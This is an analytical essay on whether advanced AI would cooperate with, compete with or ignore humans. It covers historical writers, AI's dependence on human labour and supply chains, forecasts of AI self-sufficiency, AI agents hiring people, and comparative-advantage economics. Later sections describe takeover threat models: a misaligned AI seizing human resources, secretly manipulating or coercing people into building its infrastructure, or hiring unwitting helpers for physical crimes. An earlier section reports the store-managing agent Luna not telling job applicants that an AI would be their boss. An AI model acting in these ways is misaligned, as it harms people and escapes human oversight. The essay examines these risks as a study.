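# Would advanced AI ignore, depend on, or compete with humans? The argument from relative capability

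## The claim that relative capability decides how AI would treat humans

For more than 150 years, writers have tried to work out how machines that rivalled or surpassed humans would treat them. A common answer is that this depends only on relative capability, meaning how well AI systems achieve goals compared with humans. On this view, a weak AI would rely on people and work with them, an AI of roughly human ability would compete with them, and a far more capable AI would have as little to do with people as people have to do with ants.

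This answer is appealing partly because it needs no theory of what the AI is trying to do. The better-known case for concern about AI starts from goals. The physicist Stephen Hawking put that case briefly in a Reddit question session, which the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) summarises. He thought the risk comes from competence, not from malice. On his view, a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, will be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people are in trouble if those goals do not match their own. Researchers call an AI misaligned when its goals differ from what the people it affects want. The term does not imply that the AI is hostile, or even that it has an inner life. Saying that an AI wants something can mean only that its behaviour steers towards it.

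### The three conditionals

Written out in full, the claim runs as follows.

1. If AI systems are less capable than humans, they need humans, and so they cooperate with them.
2. If AI systems are about as capable as humans, they want what humans have and can contest it, and so they compete with them.
3. If AI systems are far more capable than humans, they need nothing from humans, and so they ignore them.

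Each conditional depends on two inferences, one from the AI's relative capability to what it needs or wants, and one from those needs or wants to how it behaves. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is right. For example, an AI that needs people could get what it needs by force or deceit, and an AI that needs nothing from them could still harm them.

To compete with humans, an AI needs both a motive and the means. A weak AI may have a use for the electricity that people consume, but it cannot seize it, and people have leverage over it because they can withhold things from it or act against it, for instance by switching it off. An AI of vastly greater ability could take the electricity, and human leverage over it would be slight. If it still left people alone, it must lack any motive to interfere, since it would have little reason to fear them. The claim therefore implies that as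 capability rises, the danger to humans first grows with the AI's means and then shrinks because its motive disappears. The predicted drop in danger needs an argument, since greater ability does not by itself take a motive away.

### What the conditionals take for granted

Phrases like "less capable" and "far more capable" assume that humans and AI systems can be ranked on a single scale, but an AI can be better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicted in *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), an essay for Playboy, that human talents would become as hard to sell as human muscle, while gardeners, construction workers and fishermen would keep their jobs longer because their work requires mobility and dexterity. An AI with those abilities would be far better than humans at reasoning but worse at repairing its own power line. The conditionals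 would then imply both that it ignores people and that it cooperates with them. It is safer to compare capability task by task, and to refer to an overall level only when the scale is specified.

The claim also assumes that an AI needs people less as it becomes more capable. But how much it needs them depends on what it can do without them. An AI could design chips better than any living engineer and still depend on people to mine the materials and assemble the machines. It could do without people entirely only if its machinery could maintain and reproduce itself, and surpassing human intelligence would not automatically make it self-sufficient in this way.

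The meaning of "need" also shifts. A weak AI needs humans in the sense that it needs their cooperation. When defenders of the claim add that a far superior AI needs nothing from humans, they have to mean that it has no use for human cooperation or for anything humans own or occupy. An AI could have no use for human labour but still have a use for the land under a city.

Agents with very different aims can need similar things, which is a problem for the further premise that a wide gap in capability removes conflicts of interest. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve other goals, and the usual examples are energy and staying in operation. Two parties whose ultimate goals have nothing in common may therefore still want the same power supply.

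Lastly, the claim requires that cooperating, competing and ignoring be the only possibilities. People rule some animals, breed others for food and keep a few for company, so the list looks incomplete. "Ignoring" is also ambiguous. An AI that is indifferent to people, giving their welfare no weight, might leave them alone or might destroy them in the course of doing something else, so indifference doesn't ensure the harmlessness that the claim implies. Hawking's illustration, in the World Economic Forum summary, is a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who bears ants no malice but whose reservoir floods an anthill.

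### The history of the claim

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared on 13 June 1863 as a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines. He argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, so people are breeding their own successors, and man will eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Butler thought it reasonable to expect that machines would treat humans kindly, because they would depend on humans to feed and repair them, to turn dead machines into new ones, and above all to help them reproduce.

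Butler's machines surpass humans in power and self-control but still depend on them. They are kind to humans because they need them, however capable the machines are. The earliest statement of the dependence argument therefore already separates need from capability, which the modern version does not distinguish. Butler was less sure how long the need would last. He writes that the reproduction of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he says the dependence will hold only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own, and adds that it is in humans' interest to give them such organs. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant as a joke, but the ending is consistent with his account of machInes' need for humans as a temporary protection.

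The letter was the first part Butler wrote of what became his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), as he recalled in the preface to the revised edition. An imaginary author quoted in the novel finds "no security" against machines becoming conscious in the fact that they have little consciousness now, because a mollusc has little too and machines have advanced far faster than animals. Capability is different from consciousness, but the same reasoning applies to it, since the present limits of machines can reassure people only for as long as those limits last.

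The idea that superior machines would keep to themselves had been suggested by the 1960s. Near the end of Clarke's essay, the ultraintelligent machines live in the depths of the sea or in orbit. Their society and the human one touch "continuously but lightly", with no areas of conflict. His remote analogy is the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper as a self-contained farming society within a larger one. He also reports a suggestion that the machines would eventually head out into the galaxy. Earlier in the essay, however, he asks what the optimum human population would be in a world that machines run, and he allows that one mathematically possible answer is zero. He does not explain why machines with that much influence over the size of the human population would have no conflicts with humans.

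Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison gives a reason to expect such a machine to stop serving humans, but no reason to expect it to leave them in peace, since humans have harmed chimpanzees.

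In *Artificial, Intelligent, and Completely Uninterested in You* (2012), the novelist Tracy Atkins complained that discussion of AI recognised only friendly and unfriendly machines and left out uninterested ones. He conjectured that an AI's lack of interest in humanity might increase with the gap in intelligence, so that an AI that was friendly or hostile in its early stages would grow out of it. This comes close to describing AI's treatment of humans as a function of relative capability. It requires that an AI's attitudes change as its abilities improve, which is a stronger assumption than that it gets better at pursuing the goals it has.

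Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks, gives the fullest defence of the idea. He had sounded much less hopeful in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, from about 2011. There he expected users to give self-improving AIs many different goals, often at least partly in conflict with human ones, and expected the laws of physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals dominated. In 2015, a questioner on Reddit quoted part of that passage and asked whether he still believed it. He did not retract it in his reply, which appears in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*. He guessed that the biggest threat to humans would come from other humans, because they share similar goals, and referred the questioner to a more optimistic answer he had already given.

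Schmidhuber supports that optimistic answer with two arguments. The first is that people take an interest in those they can compete or collaborate with: politicians in politicians, children in children of the same age, and goats in goats. Supersmart AIs will therefore be interested mostly in one another, and will think about humans about as much as humans think about ants. The second is that advanced robots would have little reason to care much about the Earth's surface. Humans live in a thin biosphere whose oxygen makes many robots rust, on a planet that receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, while the asteroid belt holds material for innumerable self-replicating factories.

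He repeated the argument about attention in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would at first be extremely interested in humans, out of curiosity about life, civilisation and their own origins, and would later emigrate. He told the newspaper that the time to be afraid of anybody is when you share goals and have to fight over them, but added that shared goals also make collaboration and love possible.

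Schmidhuber's reasoning depends less on relative capability than it first appears to. Politicians watch other politicians because they want the same offices, however talented their rivals are. On his account, a difference in goals protects humans, so he needs to show that a gap in intelligence leads to a difference in goals. His best candidate is the argument about place, since machines that thrive in the asteroid belt would want a different habitat. But he also told The Hindu that AI would expand to wherever there are resources, and in a separate collection of his remarks he describes AIs spreading from the biosphere through the solar system and then the galaxy. AIs could spread this way without leaving Earth. He also conceded in the newspaper interview that humans have exterminated many species by accident, which shows how an indifferent party can do harm.

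Zeljko Svedic relied even more heavily on place in a 2015 essay. According to World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?*, a blog reply from May of that year, Svedic expected an advanced AI's goals to take it deep into the Arctic and then to the stars. It would regard people much as rocket builders regard bees. The builders might destroy a hive or two to make room for a launch pad, but they would feel no ill will and destroy no more than they had to. The blogger thought most talk of superintelligence absurd but reluctantly sided with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The blogger argued that an AI would need vast amounts of space and energy, which humans control and may not be willing to give up, so conflict is more likely than separation. Svedic's analogy also allows for some harm to people, so the separation it describes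 is incomplete.

In a recent version of the argument from an online forum, whether machines compete with humans or ignore them depends on how their intelligence compares with that of humans. Its author expects machines of comparable intelligence to compete with humans for resources, and perhaps also to make use of humans, whose sight, hearing and thought evolution has refined over millions of years. Far more intelligent machines would use other resources, much as a solar panel takes little that ants live on, and would need less energy to leave things alone than to clear them away. The author grants that such machines would sometimes harm people and disputes only that they would kill everyone. Another participant objected that the argument depends on a resource nobody can name, since humans already use nuclear and solar power. The participant added that more powerful beings have so far used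 more energy than weaker ones, and that a superintelligence that needs nothing humans need would have to run on undiscovered physics.

### What would follow for catastrophic risk

Most proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of whole societies or the species, aim either to keep control of the systems or to give them goals that include human welfare. Schmidhuber doubts both approaches. In a Reddit answer recorded by FastML, he guessed that there is no lasting way to control systems much smarter than humans, and in the *Q&A* he wrote that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist seem doomed. He hopes instead that humans and AIs will have few conflicting goals. If the claim about relative capability held, that hope would be well founded, because an AI that didn't care about humans would still be safe if it were weak enough to need them or strong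 enough to have no use for anything of theirs.

If the claim were true, the practical advice would change too. The danger would lie in a middle range of capability, and developers in that range might reasonably hurry through it, since each further gain would bring the AI closer to losing interest in humans. But if a misaligned AI keeps its reasons for wanting what humans have, hurrying makes it more capable and leaves humans with less leverage. Even if the claim is true, an AI that improves gradually becomes a rival before it becomes indifferent, so people would have to get through the rivalry first.

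The claim would also have to hold for nearly every very capable AI, and Schmidhuber expected many users to build many AIs with different goals. Even if most of them leave for the asteroid belt, the safety of people on Earth depends on the ones that stay.

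## What AI needs from humans, and when that need could end

The claim about relative capability assumes that AI systems need people less as they become more capable. Farm machinery has improved for centuries, yet it needs people as much as ever. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that farmers would probably lose well over 90 per cent of their yields if they gave up their tractors, weeders and tillers. But if people stopped farming altogether, yields would fall by 100 per cent, just as they would have in the year 1000, because the machines would sit idle.

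The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive. An AI could likewise account for most of an industry's output and still produce nothing there on its own.

### Skill, independence and power to harm

"More capable" covers three different quantities. Skill is how well a system does the tasks people set it. Independence is the share of its output it could still produce if humans stopped cooperating. Power to harm is the damage it could do to people if it acted against them. In AI systems, one of these can increase without the others, whereas in wolves they rise together, because a wolf that hunts well can feed itself and can also hurt people.

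An AI could outdo every living mathematician and still be unable to replace a failed transformer, the heavy equipment that converts the grid's electricity to a voltage a data centre can use. It could diagnose the fault and order a new unit, but factory workers would have to build the unit and a crew haul it into place and connect it. Even in office work, AI does less unaided than its skill would suggest. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In software engineering (SWE), Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports striking results on enormous projects, but mainly those that need few new ideas and have results that are easy to check. People still have to choose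 the projects and supply the computers.

Unlike AI, a bacterium feeds, repairs and copies itself without help, but it cannot do arithmetic. The physicist Wilczek (2019) noted in *Ecology of Intelligence* that brains repair themselves and grow from units that reproduce, while chips are delicate and made in expensive clean rooms. He concluded that AI would not surpass human intelligence for decades at least. AI's skills have since grown faster than that suggests, but chips are still made in clean rooms, so his observation now seems to describe a limit on AI's independence more than on its intelligence.

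The power to harm doesn't reliably come with either of the other two. Software that shut down a country's grid could kill a great many people, but it would also cut off its own electricity. A small automated mine and factory in a remote desert might keep itself going for centuries with hardly any means of hurting anyone. People's safety depends heavily on the order in which the three arrive, and independence won't necessarily come before the power to harm.

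### Who keeps AI systems running

An AI system needs electricity, cooling, chips, raw materials, transport, repairs, money and a legal owner. In late 2026, people do part of the work of providing each of these. Utility staff run the power stations and the grid, though software handles much of the moment-to-moment control, and crews mend the lines and substations. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so data centres have pumps, fans and chillers, and technicians who fix leaks and replace dead parts.

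In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee went through much of the rest of the chain. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics and self-driving cars for years, suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people on because machines break. At the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which AI companies rely on for their chips, thousands of people look after particular machines and know which settings prevent which faults. Much of that knowledge is unwritten.

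The other physical jobs are spread across the world. Miners dig out the quartz and metals, and drivers and ships' crews move them. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, but a self-driving lorry still needs someone to unload it. Lee's examples of work that needs a human body include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and crawling under buildings to connect it. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do what its machines cannot. Cotra guesses that the present AI population relies on tens of millions of people, but she stresses that she doesn't know the number and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them.

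AI needs money and a legal owner only because people control the things it uses, so both needs give humans leverage over it. Customers and investors pay for the electricity and chips, and companies own the data centres and sign the contracts, since AI systems generally cannot do so in their own name. If humans vanished, an AI would still need a working power station, but it would no longer have to pay bills or hold a lease.

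### AI agents that hire people

Some AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, already recruit people for physical work. The best-documented case is a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and the job of running the shop. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants and hired two people. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company's explanation that Luna "knew that she needed them".

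Luna, an AI store manager, relies on people in several ways. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs signed the lease, helped with permits and is the staff's legal employer. Luna did not tell applicants at the start of their interviews that an AI would be their boss, and it forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, though it persuaded one employee to come in at the last minute. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Luna dismissed a worker in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that humans reviewed and carried out the decision.

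The shop does not support itself either. Its rent is $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in all, and by September it was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Unless sales improve, it will survive only as long as its owners are willing to fund the experiment.

Andon Labs also runs a café through an AI manager. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without help. It still needed the café's staff for practical knowledge as well as physical work. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that the manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

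An open market for such work appeared in February 2026, when the website RentAHuman began letting agents post jobs through software interfaces. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported one offer of $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another to collect a package from a post office. The article described the site as probably a gimmick. Early on, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents. RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles.

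It is less clear how much of the hiring AI agents do on their own. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through software interfaces, but people can use those too, so autonomous agents may not have posted all 99. Only 37 of the 303 jobs were labelled "completed", and 35 of those showed no filled places. The site is good evidence that plenty of people will sign up to work for an AI, but it provides only weak evidence that AI agents make much use of them yet.

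### Robots in late 2026

An AI that didn't hire people would need machines to do the same work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were operating in 2025, and that more than 600,000 were installed that year. They do a great deal of manufacturing, but they are typically arms that stay in one place and repeat a narrow set of movements.

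Humanoid robots, which could in principle take over jobs designed for people, are far rarer. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 in 2025. Most could not do much useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. The robotics federation's first count, reported in DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, was about 7,000 sold, for industrial and professional use only. Many of those buyers wanted training data for AI models, and carmakers that test humanoids typically use fewer than ten.

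Robots also depend on people for training data. The internet has little material from which a robot can learn how hands move, so companies now pay gig workers to wear cameras and film themselves washing dishes and doing other chores (Komando, 2026, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*).

If robots did become useful, production could grow quickly. Denain and Rivière imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027 and ask how many humanoids the world could be making by the end of 2030. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. The main limits are the time it takes to build factories and the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the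 expansion, and that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people. They leave out the help that robots could give in building more robots, which would speed up production later.

### Self-sufficient AI and production supremacy

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test for when AI would no longer need humans. She calls AI self-sufficient if the AI systems and their physical infrastructure could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The AIs would first have to maintain the power supply, buildings and chips they run on. They might fit in more copies for a while by writing more efficient software, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive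 events like geomagnetic storms.

Whether AI passes the test depends on how much of the work people have handed over, as well as on what AI can do. Suppose an AI could run a power station through robots, but nobody has built the robots and people still run the station. If everyone died that day, the AI might lose its electricity before it could use that ability.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. An automatic summary of her forecasts for 2026 gives a probability of 2.5 per cent by the end of that year. In the interview with Lee, Cotra said she based the ten-year figure on expecting companies to automate physical and software work in parallel, and AI to become much more intelligent overall. She argues that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, fabs and the makers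 of fab equipment will race to automate themselves because that is faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the production chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

A later post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence sets thresholds for any sector of the economy, based on how much its output would fall if people left it. If output would fall by *H* percent, the sector's independence from people is 100 − *H* percent.

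- At adequacy, *H* drops below 100 for the first time, and machines working alone can just about produce something.
- At parity, removing the people would slow the sector down less than removing the AIs would.
- At supremacy, *H* is negative, so output would rise if the people left.

Chess passed the last threshold long ago. A human paired with a chess computer can avoid losing to another computer by deferring to the machine on every move, but the human then contributes nothing.

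Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production. AI production covers chips, fabs, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. At production supremacy, people would add nothing to any physical task with a measurable result, such as mining ore or launching something into space. She places this well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient.

The route she expects AI to take there is the best argument available for the premise that need falls as capability rises. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and could reach parity in a couple of years and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could learn new skills, including mining and electrical engineering, from orders of magnitude less data than present systems require. The remaining work would mostly be building enough robots and installing AI in enough places. On this account,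 skill does produce independence, after a delay. But the argument assumes that AI will get much faster at learning physical work, and that the rest of the chain involves no delays that intelligence cannot shorten.

### Lee's case for a much longer dependence

Lee believes there are such obstacles. His median estimate for the arrival of self-sufficient AI is 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does. He bases this partly on what he learned from covering robots. Six years before the interview, he reported on sidewalk robots that delivered lunches at George Mason University. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of engineering work, maintenance and thin profits.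 His other example is Waymo. About ten years ago its self-driving software could handle 99 per cent of cases, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

He has more specific doubts about robot bodies. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Engineers can make aeroplanes that outperform birds in some ways, but are far from making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

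Cotra thinks good robot brains are in shorter supply than good robot bodies. Manufacturers buy footage of people doing chores, which they would hardly do if they lacked only better bodies. This gives her view some support, but it doesn't settle the matter, because video records how a hand moves and not how hard it presses. Clara Collier, the interviewer, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that today's sensors cannot even capture the signals behind human dexterity. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot might make up for poor touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar because their cameras see less well than eyes.

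Lee's other main reason is tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it's quite possible that the rest of humanity would take decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answers that companies may train AI on this knowledge, because automating fab work would be profitable. She adds that a generally intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is unsure the incentive is that strong, since replacing fab workers would save their wages but might not make the fab run much faster. Cotra replies that the bigger incentive is being able to build more fabs, which AI companies badly want.

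She also suggested that AI might skip humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee would not rule this out, but thought it might need technology that would take decades to develop.

The most important part of Lee's case for the relative-capability claim concerns partial automation. He expects companies to pair cheap specialised robots with people, so that machines do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and a person does the rest. This would reduce the number of people AI needs, but it would not make AI 95 to 99 per cent independent. If a production line has a hundred essential steps and one of them requires a person, the line stops when the person leaves. AI's independence can therefore stay at zero for years while its skills improve and the workforce supporting it shrinks,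 then jump when machines take over the last essential job.

### Evidence that would favour either forecast

Lee and Cotra would both watch humanoid robots. Lee would move towards Cotra's view if the robots became numerous, cheap and easy to repair sooner than he expects, even if their hands stayed clumsy, because factories could fit bigger knobs on their equipment. Cotra wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids manufacturers build. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would push back her estimate for the robot route.

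If specialised robots took over more and more of the chain while few companies bought humanoids, Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, since automation would still be taking over more tasks, while Lee would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role. The figures for 2025 look more like the world Lee describes, with over half a million new industrial robots and only a few thousand humanoids in professional use. Humanoid production has been doubling about every six months, but Denain and Rivière warn against relying on a trend that starts from such a small base and reflects so little productive use.

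Their work does weaken one of Lee's reasons. He allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. But an industry that was making 5 million a year at the end of 2030 and doubled its output annually would have built 100 million by the end of 2034, seven years after the surge in demand. Manufacturing capacity alone would then not rule out Cotra's ten-year estimate. The calculation assumes that humanoids can do most manual jobs by the end of 2027, and that they last long enough for most of the 100 million to still be in use. Lee doubts these assumptions most, and the robots on sale in 2026 do not show that he is wrong.

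A count of the people needed to keep AI running would be more informative than either robot figure. Cotra would like to know how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs, and to track that number over time. A steep fall in the number of people needed would suggest that her forecast is on track, although the last few thousand could be much harder to replace than the millions before them.

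### Acting against humans before self-sufficiency

Cotra thinks AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would destroy themselves too. Strictly, they would need self-sufficiency only to survive killing everyone, not to do it. Most goals give an AI a reason to keep running, but some can be achieved before it stops. A system whose only goal is a high score on a test that ends on Friday loses nothing if the power fails on Saturday. An AI that did want to survive could also overestimate its independence. Mona ordered eggs for a café that had no stove to cook them on, and a far more powerful system could similarly misjudge whether its robots could maintain the power grid.

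An AI that understood its dependence could keep the people it needed. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks for them, and that they could manipulate or coerce some humans into building the infrastructure for self-sufficiency, perhaps in secret. A misaligned AI that wanted to end its dependence would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and people could watch for those steps. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace them affordably. He thinks this would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes that nobody would put up with it. Cotra worries that the number may shrink. Once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough.

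Doing damage takes far fewer helpers than maintaining a chip industry. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an AI agent gains the physical abilities of the people it hires, such as driving cars and moving objects, and so can commit physical crimes. The helpers don't have to be willing or coerced, because they don't have to know what they are helping with. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see a task's description but not its purpose.

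## Whether being needed would protect humans

An AI that kept the people it needed might still treat them badly, as slave owners did. A more hopeful argument from economics shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

### Trading with a party that is better at everything

The argument relies on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less of other output to produce it than the other party would. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or do 20 repairs, while a human can write one report or do one repair. The AI gives up five reports to do a repair, while the human gives up only one. If they swap a repair for three reports, the human spends the hour on the repair and ends up with three reports instead of one. The AI gives up three reports instead of the five it would give up by doing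 the repair itself. Any exchange rate between one and five reports per repair leaves both of them better off.

Making the AI faster doesn't remove the gain. If it worked a thousand times as fast at both tasks, a repair would still take as long as writing five reports. A large gap in ability is therefore not enough to show that a far superior AI has no use for human work, which the relative-capability claim assumes. But the gain becomes trivial for the AI, since two extra reports add much less to an output of 100,000 an hour than to an output of 100.

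The calculation also assumes that the human is there to trade. Keeping a person alive takes food, land and energy, which might instead be used to run a second AI that does 20 repairs an hour, compared with the human's one. Even if these resources could run only a tenth of an AI, they would yield two repairs an hour, so total output would rise if the human disappeared and the resources were used this way. The first AI would have a reason to take the resources even if they could run only a fortieth of another AI. It gains two reports an hour from trading with the human, and a fortieth of an AI would write two and a half.

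If the human owns the land and energy, an AI that respects property has to pay for them, and the human might live on the rent without working. In that case ownership protects the human. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better for the AI than ignoring them, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking what they have.

### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work, and the horses

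*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), set off a long argument on this subject. Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that the amount of AI would be limited by computing power, or compute, which human brains don't use. In his example, AI could use some compute to produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so AI does the engineering and the human doctor keeps the appointment. Smith thinks this would hold even if computing became cheaper, because a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do, which would raise the cost of using it for anything else.

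When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he noted that many readers thought he had promised good jobs however capable AI became. He had claimed only that such jobs were possible, provided that something limits AI without also limiting humans. A shortage of compute would meet that condition, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too. If AI owners can use more energy to get more compute, they may bid up its price until other people can't afford fuel, electricity or food. Markets have already had a similar effect on water from the Colorado River, most of which goes to agribusiness, sometimes leaving nearby households short.

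Smith doubts this would happen. He argues that something other than energy must be limiting chip production, because energy prices have changed little while the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. He also expects that most governments would step in before people starved, and in 2026 he described his essay as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. His argument about chip factories seems weaker over the long run, because if robots came to build and run the factories, much of the remaining cost would be energy, land and materials, which people also use.

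Workers can keep a comparative advantage and still lose their jobs, as horses did. After motor vehicles arrived, horses were still relatively good at pulling things, but their numbers collapsed. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924. He writes that there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Smith also thinks horses' work became worth less than their upkeep, but puts less weight on feed, which was getting cheaper, and more on urban land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals.

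Horses owned nothing and could not vote, and people decided how many of them to breed. Humans are in a much better position because they have property and votes, but these protect them whether or not they have a comparative advantage. A blog reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that the concept relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations very different from those it was meant for. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the narrower point that comparative advantage does not settle how much people would earn, how many would have jobs, or who would get most of the gains.

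### What happens to wages

Two economic models address the question about earnings. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computation first. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of labour for the ones that only people can do holds back the whole economy and keeps wages high.

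In this model, automation at first raises wages because it makes the economy more productive. Later it lowers them because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85 per cent, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. From then on, a worker is interchangeable with a machine and earns the same return as a unit of capital.

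Korinek and Suh also simulate how this might happen over time. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines can do the last tasks. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The economy ends up growing by 18 per cent a year. With the values they use, wages fall by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5. The model doesn't include the price of food, so it can't be used to tell whether anyone could live on the lower wage.

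The results are much better for workers if machines still cannot do some tasks. In another simulation, wages collapse during rapid automation but start growing again from about the ninth year, because a long tail of tasks remains that only people can do. Societies could create such a tail by reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. But when the model includes something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, workers eventually lose their scarcity, however many tasks are left to them. In a simulation where the fixed resource takes 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital by about the 25th year. Smith's exception for energy is an example of this problem.

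Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more cheerful conclusion. He assumes that AI can eventually do any work if it has enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which doesn't. An efficient economy uses AI in all the bottleneck work, although people can go on doing some of it too. If comparative advantage left some of that work to people alone, their part would stay the same size while AI's part grew with compute, and the human part would limit the growth of the whole economy.

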